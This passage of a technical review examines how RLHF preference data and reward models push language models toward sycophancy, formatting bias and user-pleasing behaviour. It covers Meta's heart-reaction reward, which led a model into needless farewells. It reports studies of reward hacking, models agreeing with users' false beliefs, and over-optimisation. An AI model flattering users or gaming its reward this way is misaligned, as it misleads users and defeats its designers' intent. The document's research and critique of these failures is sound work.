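*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) has the best current data. It analysed three datasets, hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public comparing answers from different models, and Community Alignment collects comparisons from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. Its judgements of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test examples.

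In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf, about 59% in Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The invented 60/40 split is therefore close to the actual split in two of the three datasets.

However, these totals include many cases in which the user was right, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Results for false claims varied a lot. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, annotators in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 points. The difference was only 3.4 points in hh-rlhf, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee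 and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

This weakens the explanation, but amplification doesn't require a general preference for flattery. A small reward gap on some false claims is enough if optimisation is strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted wins rather than averaging log-odds, so their margins can't be converted directly into reward gaps.

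Shapira and colleagues raise a further possibility that their theory can't capture, because it treats each prompt separately. A dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the reward model that agreement in general earns reward.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreement with a false belief. A rater may like the answer that feels kinder to the user, even without sharing the belief, or may hold the same misconception and prefer the answer that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic rewards and models than having strangers do the rating.

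Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, but it matters for products, because a user who clicks a thumbs-up is nearly always rating an answer to their own prompt. Meta's data are mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own prompts, showed by far the largest preference for agreement on false moral claims. But across all claims, the preference was larger in hh-rlhf, whose crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, than in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions. A direct test would have people who wrote the prompts and strangers rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

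### Measuring the gap in reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three public reward models. The models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The researchers took their prompts from a sycophancy test that Sharma and colleagues had built on trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in the muscle example. In others the user challenges the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

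For each prompt, the model generated 64 agreeing answers under a system prompt that told it to support the user's position, and 64 correcting answers under one that told it to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and the theory predicts that gentle optimisation will make the model less sycophantic there. The title *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is therefore somewhat misleading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also notes that RLHF doesn't amplify sycophancy uniformly and that the direction of the change depends on bias in the comparisons. However, the reward favoured the user's mistake on a third of prompts, which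 is enough to be a concern.

I would treat the 30 to 40% as a rough figure.

Part of the gap may be due to style, because the system prompt that produced agreement also tended to produce a more encouraging tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue. The three reward models are small by current standards, but newer ones have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in five reward models, including the one then leading a standard public ranking.

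Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, and used best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As $N$ grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic where the gap was positive and less sycophantic where it was negative. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change.

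The best-of-N result is much weaker evidence about the size of the change, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. In the muscle example, it returns the agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ samples agrees. That happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen, and the figures would be the same if annotators preferred agreement only 51% of the time. The researchers also found that a public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from, but comparing one pair of models can't show that the measured gap was the cause.

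### Penalising agreement

Removing bias from annotators is hard, so Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward. On prompts with a false belief, they subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from every agreeing answer:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,A(x,y)$$

They want the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above the reference model's rate. The penalty multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, so the odds of agreement after training are

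$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{m_0}.$$

These odds equal the original odds when the second fraction is one, which gives $\lambda = \beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$. If this value is negative, training would reduce agreement even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero.

In the muscle example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.405/\beta}$, so the penalty is 0.405 for every $\beta$. Subtracting it gives both answers the same reward, and the model goes back to agreeing 20% of the time, even at $\beta = 0.1$. Usually the penalty does depend on $\beta$. In the example with the rare charming answers, it is zero at $\beta = 2$ and about 1.7 at $\beta = 0.5$, so a team that changed the strength of training would have to recalculate it.

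The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so training can still favour the better-written ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This holds only the average level of sycophancy steady, so sycophancy could still rise on some prompts while it falls on others.

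$A$ is hard to compute. Developers need a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality even when an answer endorses a belief only through which points it includes. As with the sycophancy score in GPT-5's training, the model may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. The training process therefore also needs a way to determine whether the user is wrong.

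Even a perfect penalty would leave the model endorsing the muscle myth 20% of the time, because the penalty only prevents training from amplifying the reference model's sycophancy. The theory doesn't explain that initial sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers one explanation for it on factual questions: models are supposed to use information in the prompt, but they give the user's opinion too much weight.

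Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty. They leave open how much better a minimal correction would work in practice than cruder ones.

### An earlier test with a probe

*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) gives evidence that penalties can reduce sycophancy. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman trained one inside a reward model to recognise sycophantic answers, using about 400 labelled examples, and subtracted its score from the reward. They weighted the penalty so that it varied between answers about three-quarters as much as the reward did.

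Papadatos and Freedman then asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. The user either said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive, and sycophancy was measured by how much the user's opinion swayed the comments. When a reward model called UltraRM selected the best of $N$ answers, for $N$ up to 32, sycophancy increased with $N$, but it decreased with $N$ when the penalty was added.

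This was a favourable test because one of the probe's four training sets consisted of feedback on other poems, and because selecting among answers is easier than training a model, which could learn to evade the probe. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with general performance to future work. Liking a poem is also not a false belief, so they tested a broader penalty than the one Shapira and colleagues derived.

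With a second reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-N selection reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have picked up less bias because it learned only from AI-generated comparisons, or that it may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. Either way, the result fits the theory that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the reward. But when OpenChat-3.5 was trained by reinforcement learning on Starling-RM, it became slightly more sycophantic. The difference was small and the test used only 100 poems. If the difference is real, best-of-N and reinforcement learning can change sycophancy in opposite directions with the same reward model. The main behavioural test by Shapira and colleagues, which used best-of-N, may then not predict the effect of reinforcement learning.

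Later work also suggests that sycophancy is hard to isolate inside a reward model. Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases by erasing a single direction from the model's activations. This reduced biases involving length, expressed uncertainty and the order of answers, but it worked less well on sycophancy. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, which came from subtracting a score, but it does make a simple probe look less dependable.

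*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an alternative to probes, in which developers build the reward from written criteria. If sycophancy is one of the criteria, they can see how much it contributes to the reward and change its weight.

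## What annotators' judgements add to the model

A preference for agreement isn't the only thing a model can accidentally learn from annotators' labels. Some labels record no settled preference, because the annotator was required to choose an answer. Others record a real preference that people outside the annotator pool don't share. Annotators may also reward a surface feature, such as bold type, that has little to do with an answer's quality. A developer who confuses these problems is likely to choose the wrong fix. For example, hiring a more diverse group of annotators won't help if none of them has a view on the question.

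### Ratings that don't repeat

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators do the same. They looked for signs of this in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, also out of 100.

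The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Two answers to the same prompt can deserve different ratings, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers. In PluriHarms, more than half of the 673 pairs were prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It is 55% in a robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold but 43,933 pairs.

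The clearest evidence of inconsistent scoring in PRISM is 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same answer from the same model more than once and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15.

The researchers sorted these cases by hand and judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of them. In 14, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. One person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion or carelessness, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

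PluriHarms found that when the same request was worded in two ways, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this rate comes from only three pairs of prompts. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Random labels weaken the right preference that a model learns, but they don't teach it a new one. Suppose 80% of annotators with a real view prefer answer A, but 40% of all labels are coin flips. Then 68% of the labels will favor A. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, which has about the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

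Errors that share a direction are worse, because collecting more labels doesn't remove them. The PluriHarms pairs include examples of both kinds. In two pairs, the average ratings of the two wordings were within about a point of each other. On one of those pairs, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out. The two versions of the reactor request, however, averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording alone shifted the average rating by about 15 points.

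Ghafouri and colleagues claim more broadly that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random samples of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

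The paper's abstract makes these results sound stronger than they are. It reports that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In the appendix, the verdict flips on 17 prompts when only the consistent half votes and on 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The appendix doesn't derive the 18.6% figure from these counts, but their total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated this way, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped closer to 11% of verdicts.

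A more serious problem with the measure of inconsistency is that prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Someone who gives every prompt about animal cruelty a 90 will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes teasing a cat from torturing it. The "inconsistent" half may therefore include some of the more careful annotators, and removing them could make the reward model stricter and cruder. Having annotators rate identical prompts more than once would be a fairer test of whether their views are stable.

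### A hypothesis about strained annotators

Averaging also fails if working conditions push many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distress could do this. People who spend long periods labelling material about abuse or suicide might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and put off practical advice.

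This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have direct evidence that preference annotators were affected or that any particular model learned from them. In their illustrative example, a fifth of labels come from strained annotators, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. An even split becomes 53 to 47, which gives a reward gap of 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gave the comforting answer half the time before training would give it 77% of the time afterwards.

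Large annotation projects may offer less protection than their size suggests, because many annotators share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Statistically, they are equivalent to about 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure, though not larger.

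The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that annotators will favor validating answers more as they are exposed to more distressing material. Testing this would require records on individual annotators, which only developers and their contractors have. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a pilot study on public models, since outsiders can at least check whether validation is concentrated in replies to people in distress. I would put little weight on a positive result, because a developer who set out to build a supportive model would presumably want the same pattern, with warm replies to someone grieving and plain ones to someone asking about tax. The paper lists intentional design among the alternative explanations.

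### Whose preferences the labels record

Some labels are stable and sincere but still unrepresentative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review several studies of this problem. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which language they label toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with people who are Western, white, college-educated and young. These studies relate labels or outputs to people's characteristics, but they don't compare a model before and after preference training, so they can't show that this training introduced the bias.

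*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) is the best-known study of dialect, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it tested models only up to GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues showed language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked them about the speakers. The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to recommend convicting its speakers of crimes or sentencing them to death. When asked openly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable associations. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences widened this discrepancy by hiding the prejudice without removing it. They compared different models, which is weaker evidence than testing one model before and after that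 training.

The finding that InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3's social bias does come from a before-and-after comparison. In both cases, the finding is that preference training failed to remove an existing bias. None of these studies traces one group's preferences from the labels through a reward model to a deployed model's behaviour.

It's easy to see how that could happen, though. Suppose 80% of annotators come from a group that prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one 70% of the time. The other 20% come from a group that prefers the gentle reply 90% of the time. Overall, annotators choose the blunt reply in 58% of comparisons, because

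$$0.8\times 0.7 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

If the reference model gives each reply half the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the blunt reply to 96%. People in the smaller group, who would choose that reply one time in ten, now get it almost every time. An A/B test that averages over all users could still show an improvement.

Some disagreements between groups come from different interpretations of the instructions rather than different values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something the user can act on. Each could apply their own reading consistently. A developer who mistakes this for a clash of values might build a separate reward model for each group when clearer instructions would have been enough.

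### Lists, bold type and jargon

The best evidence about how a bias passes from the labels to the model concerns surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. Long answers may contain more information, so counting how often they win doesn't show that a reward model favours length itself. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, and ideally differed only in that feature.

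They gave pairs like this to four reward models and to three commercial models acting as judges. They also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, averaged over the features. The reward models disagreed with it more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. The judges also had biases, including a strong preference for sycophantic answers.

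A high skew isn't necessarily an error, because people may share the preference. The models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and miscalibration on this feature was among the lowest. The skew towards longer answers was much smaller, at 60.1%, but the models' choices differed from people's more often on length than on lists.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences,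 but the difference in sign matters more, because it means that people, on average, slightly disliked the features the reward model favoured.

The imbalance in the data is a plausible cause, but this analysis can't establish it. For example, jargon might be correlated with expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model could learn that correlation even if no annotator liked the jargon itself.

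Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, provide stronger evidence about cause because they put the bias into the data themselves. From a public dataset of preference pairs, they removed every example containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers were identical except that the winner had bold type or a list. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it preferred the formatted version of otherwise identical answers.

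| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold, after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% amounts to 500 pairs at most. The researchers had removed all other examples of the format, so the added pairs were the only evidence about it, and they all favoured the formatted answer. In ordinary data, examples in which the plain answer won would partly offset a few hundred biased pairs, so the same number of bad labels might not corrupt a reward model. But some formats are rare in ordinary data too. In one collection of 700,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, only about 2% of answers contained bold type, so a few careless annotators could strongly influence how a reward model scores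 it.

Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with these reward models, which allowed them to compare each model before and after. Meta's Llama-3-8B-it already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used both more often after DPO. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no examples of either format. The 57.5% preference for bold that remained after the cleaning may have been enough to cause this, or the reward model may have given higher scores to something else that tends to accompany formatting.

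Starting from a less heavily formatted model, PPO and a version of DPO that collects fresh answers in rounds both amplified the formatting more than ordinary DPO did with the same number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a model that keeps generating new answers during training has more chances to find what the reward model overvalues. Exploration is probably part of the explanation, but PPO also started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and the repeated version of DPO updated its reference model after every round. Both choices allow the model to drift further, so the experiment doesn't isolate exploration as the cause.

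### What annotators are supposed to be doing

If people like lists, a reward model that favours them may or may not be biased. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) argues that this depends on why the developers asked annotators for their judgements, and distinguishes three possible reasons.

Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tested applicants for the annotation work partly on agreement with the researchers' own labels. If annotators have this role, a label is biased when the designers would have chosen differently. Having few annotators from some part of the world isn't then a defect in itself, though users there may have good reason to object to the arrangement.

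Alternatively, annotators may be providing evidence about something the designers don't know. For a factual question, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, bias means getting the answer wrong, and three pharmacists provide better evidence than 300 members of the public. But when annotators are asked whether most people would find a joke offensive, the bias to avoid is an unrepresentative sample, and a minority who aren't offended are part of the correct answer. Diversity among annotators can matter for factual questions too, because people in a particular group may notice harms that outsiders miss.

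The third possibility is that annotators have authority to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions bind the developers because its members represent the public. Here, bias means an unfair process, such as choosing unrepresentative members or removing those who disagree with the company. Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has also agreed to be bound by their decisions. Contractors hired because they agree with the researchers therefore lack this authority.

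Whether to remove the permissive half of the annotators in PluriHarms depends on what the annotators' job is. If it is to apply a company's safety policy, the company can check which half applies it better. If it is to estimate what the public considers harmful, removing the permissive half would make the estimate too strict, unless those people had no opinion. If it is to decide the policy, removing them would deny one side a say because its members seemed indecisive.

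Developers don't always tell annotators which role they have. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but these words could refer to company policy, public opinion or the annotator's own standards. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. That seems plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that gives annotators different instructions for judging the same answers.

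Coyne recommends separating the questions and collecting labels for each in its own way. Designers could decide on tone, qualified annotators could check facts, a representative sample could judge offensiveness, and a group with real authority could decide how the model handles political controversies. Someone would still have to weigh the resulting rewards against each other, and OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that changing that balance can easily go wrong.

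### Checking annotators for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a cheap check in which annotators unknowingly rate some items twice. They suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and showing each repeat at least 20 items after the original. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A more thorough version also rewords some items to find prompts where the phrasing determines the answer. For important datasets, they recommend repeating 20 to 30% of the items after a week or two and interviewing some of the annotators, which roughly doubles the cost.

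In PluriHarms, age, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency between annotators, so developers can't avoid these checks by hiring a more reliable type of person.

The check seems worth doing because it takes little effort and would catch people who click at random. It won't catch someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", or a group that consistently prefers jargon. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. Any improvement may be modest, since random labels do little harm in theory.

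### Broader recruitment and keeping disagreement

When a model is trained on a single reward, replacing unrepresentative annotators with a more representative group may only change whose preferences lose out, although a representative group is necessary for estimating public opinion. In the example of the blunt and gentle replies, suppose the developer recruits both groups in equal numbers, so that annotators choose the blunt reply 40% of the time. After training with $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives the blunt reply less than 2% of the time, and the group that preferred it 70% of the time almost never gets it. With either pool of annotators, the trained model rarely gives one of the two replies.

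The way developers combine labels can also exaggerate a preference. If they draw five annotators at random from the original pool and record only the majority's choice, a 58% preference for the blunt reply becomes 65%. The reward gap almost doubles, from 0.32 to 0.61, before training begins. Using all five labels avoids this. Coyne recommends keeping the full split of opinion when the aim is to learn what a community thinks, but allows majority votes when there is one right answer.

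Other methods preserve more of the disagreement. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning for tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. The system models each annotator separately. The developer must still decide whose view prevails, but does so explicitly by choosing which groups should decide and in what proportions. Ramesh and colleagues instead adjust preference training to give priority to whichever group the model currently serves worst. In the blunt-and-gentle example, this would stop the developer from ignoring the smaller group, though it couldn't make one reply suit everybody.

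These methods work only if the disagreement reflects real preferences. A system that models every annotator separately, such as a personalised reward model, could fit the noise from the annotator who gave "Hello" three different scores. Checking annotators' consistency first would be sensible.

### Correcting the reward for surface features

The simplest way to deal with a bias towards some format is to delete the examples that use that format. When Zhang and colleagues tried this for bold type and lists, they lost 57% of their data. The bias largely disappeared, but the reward model became worse at picking the better answer. Its accuracy on the difficult conversations in RewardBench, a standard test of this ability, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

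Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training data through counterfactual augmentation. For example, they looked for training pairs in which neither answer used jargon, asked GPT-4o to rewrite the losing answer with jargon, and kept the original winner as the preferred answer. A reward model trained on enough of these new pairs should learn that adding jargon doesn't make a worse answer better.

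This reduced miscalibration by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 human-rated pairs per feature, increases of that size might be due to chance. The researchers attribute them to overcorrection, which makes sense because the reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy less. Every new pair marked the response with the feature as worse, so training pushed the models further from human preferences. Developers should therefore compare the reward model's preferences with people's first, and use augmentation only for features the model favours more than people do.

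People's preferences may not be the right target, especially for flattery. A developer who wants less flattery than annotators like may welcome this "overcorrection", because the annotators have failed to extend the designers' judgement, which is their role.

Zhang and colleagues also tried separating format from quality inside the reward model. Their model produces two scores, and training pushes one to track the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, so that they can keep only the second. With corrections for both formats, the preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, where 50% would mean no bias. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved in three of its four categories and dropped by about a point in the other.

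The method requires counting the unwanted feature, which is easy for bold words and much harder for vagueness. Rare features also made the correction unstable. Many training batches contained no bold type, and a first attempt at removing the preference for bold cut accuracy on ordinary conversations from 98.3% to 84.2%. Skipping the correction for those batches and sorting the training pairs by whether they contained bold type solved most of this problem.

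Reducing one bias can also make another worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a public reward model made by further training an existing one on data designed to remove several known biases, though not formatting biases. After that training, the preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

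## Training on users' reactions at Meta and Cursor

Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have trained models on how users, rather than annotators, react to the models' answers. Both companies have described the resulting problems in enough detail to trace them to particular choices about the reward.

### Predicting hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to attach a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, so it checked which reactions were associated with new users staying active into their second week. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and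 someone who already likes the chatbot is probably more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so when Meta collected a million examples from real conversations, it raised the share with hearts to 10% in the dataset. Each example contained an answer, up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. Han and colleagues call this reward model P[Love].

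The label 0 covers bad answers, but also good answers to people who never use reactions or to questthat nobody gets emotional about. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water has little reason to send a heart when the answer is right. Hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

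It predicted hearts well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta saw in A/B tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

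### Why refusals scored badly

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals. Users rarely send a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse.

Meta tried to filter the offending examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but the bias barely changed. Han and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that removing unsafe answers that received hearts doesn't add hearts to refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary answers in the training data have hearts and only 1% of refusals do. Deleting every unsafe answer would barely change either rate, so the reward model would still learn that refusals get fewer hearts. Meta left most of the data alone and relied on a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

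### The A/B test

Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Training used the same weights for all three on a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons (0.7) and on the safety reward (0.3), and varied only the weight on P[Love]. It repeatedly sampled four answers to a prompt and moved the model towards the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

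| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a million messages, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's 28% increase is well beyond chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval runs from under 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when a single enthusiastic user can send many hearts.

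Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are easier to interpret. If the helpfulness model is well calibrated, a difference of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. That is a moderate loss, but it casts some doubt on the paper's claim to have raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

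Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights. The moderate version also refused slightly fewer acceptable requests, which is consistent with P[Love] discouraging refusals in general. The paper gives no margins of error for these rates, so some of the changes may be noise.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. The length of answers changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The published A/B test results cover hearts but not retention, even though their link with retention was a main reason for choosing them.

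### Needless farewells

The aggressive version also started saying goodbye for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish several times, the model wished them well and said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues list the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend), but in one of their examples it answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

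The cause was in the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. People tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation that went well. The good conversation leads to both the heart and the farewell, so adding a farewell doesn't make a conversation better.

The farewells can't explain much of the gain in hearts. "Bye" appeared in about 2% more of the aggressive version's messages than of the baseline's. Even if each of these extra messages still received twice the usual number of hearts, they would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain presumably came from the warmer tone, which some users may really have preferred.

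Meta dealt with this by trying several weights and avoiding the high one. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest the better remedy of rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. When training adds the rewards together, a large enough gain in predicted hearts can make up for a less helpful answer, and this condition would prevent that. A farewell should then still earn a reward when the user is leaving, but not in reply to "hello".

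### Over-optimisation

Meta's aggressive version is an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the measured reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. The standard study of this is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), and later work still starts from the curve it reports.

Researchers need to know the true reward to see quality fall while the measured reward rises, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then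 fell.

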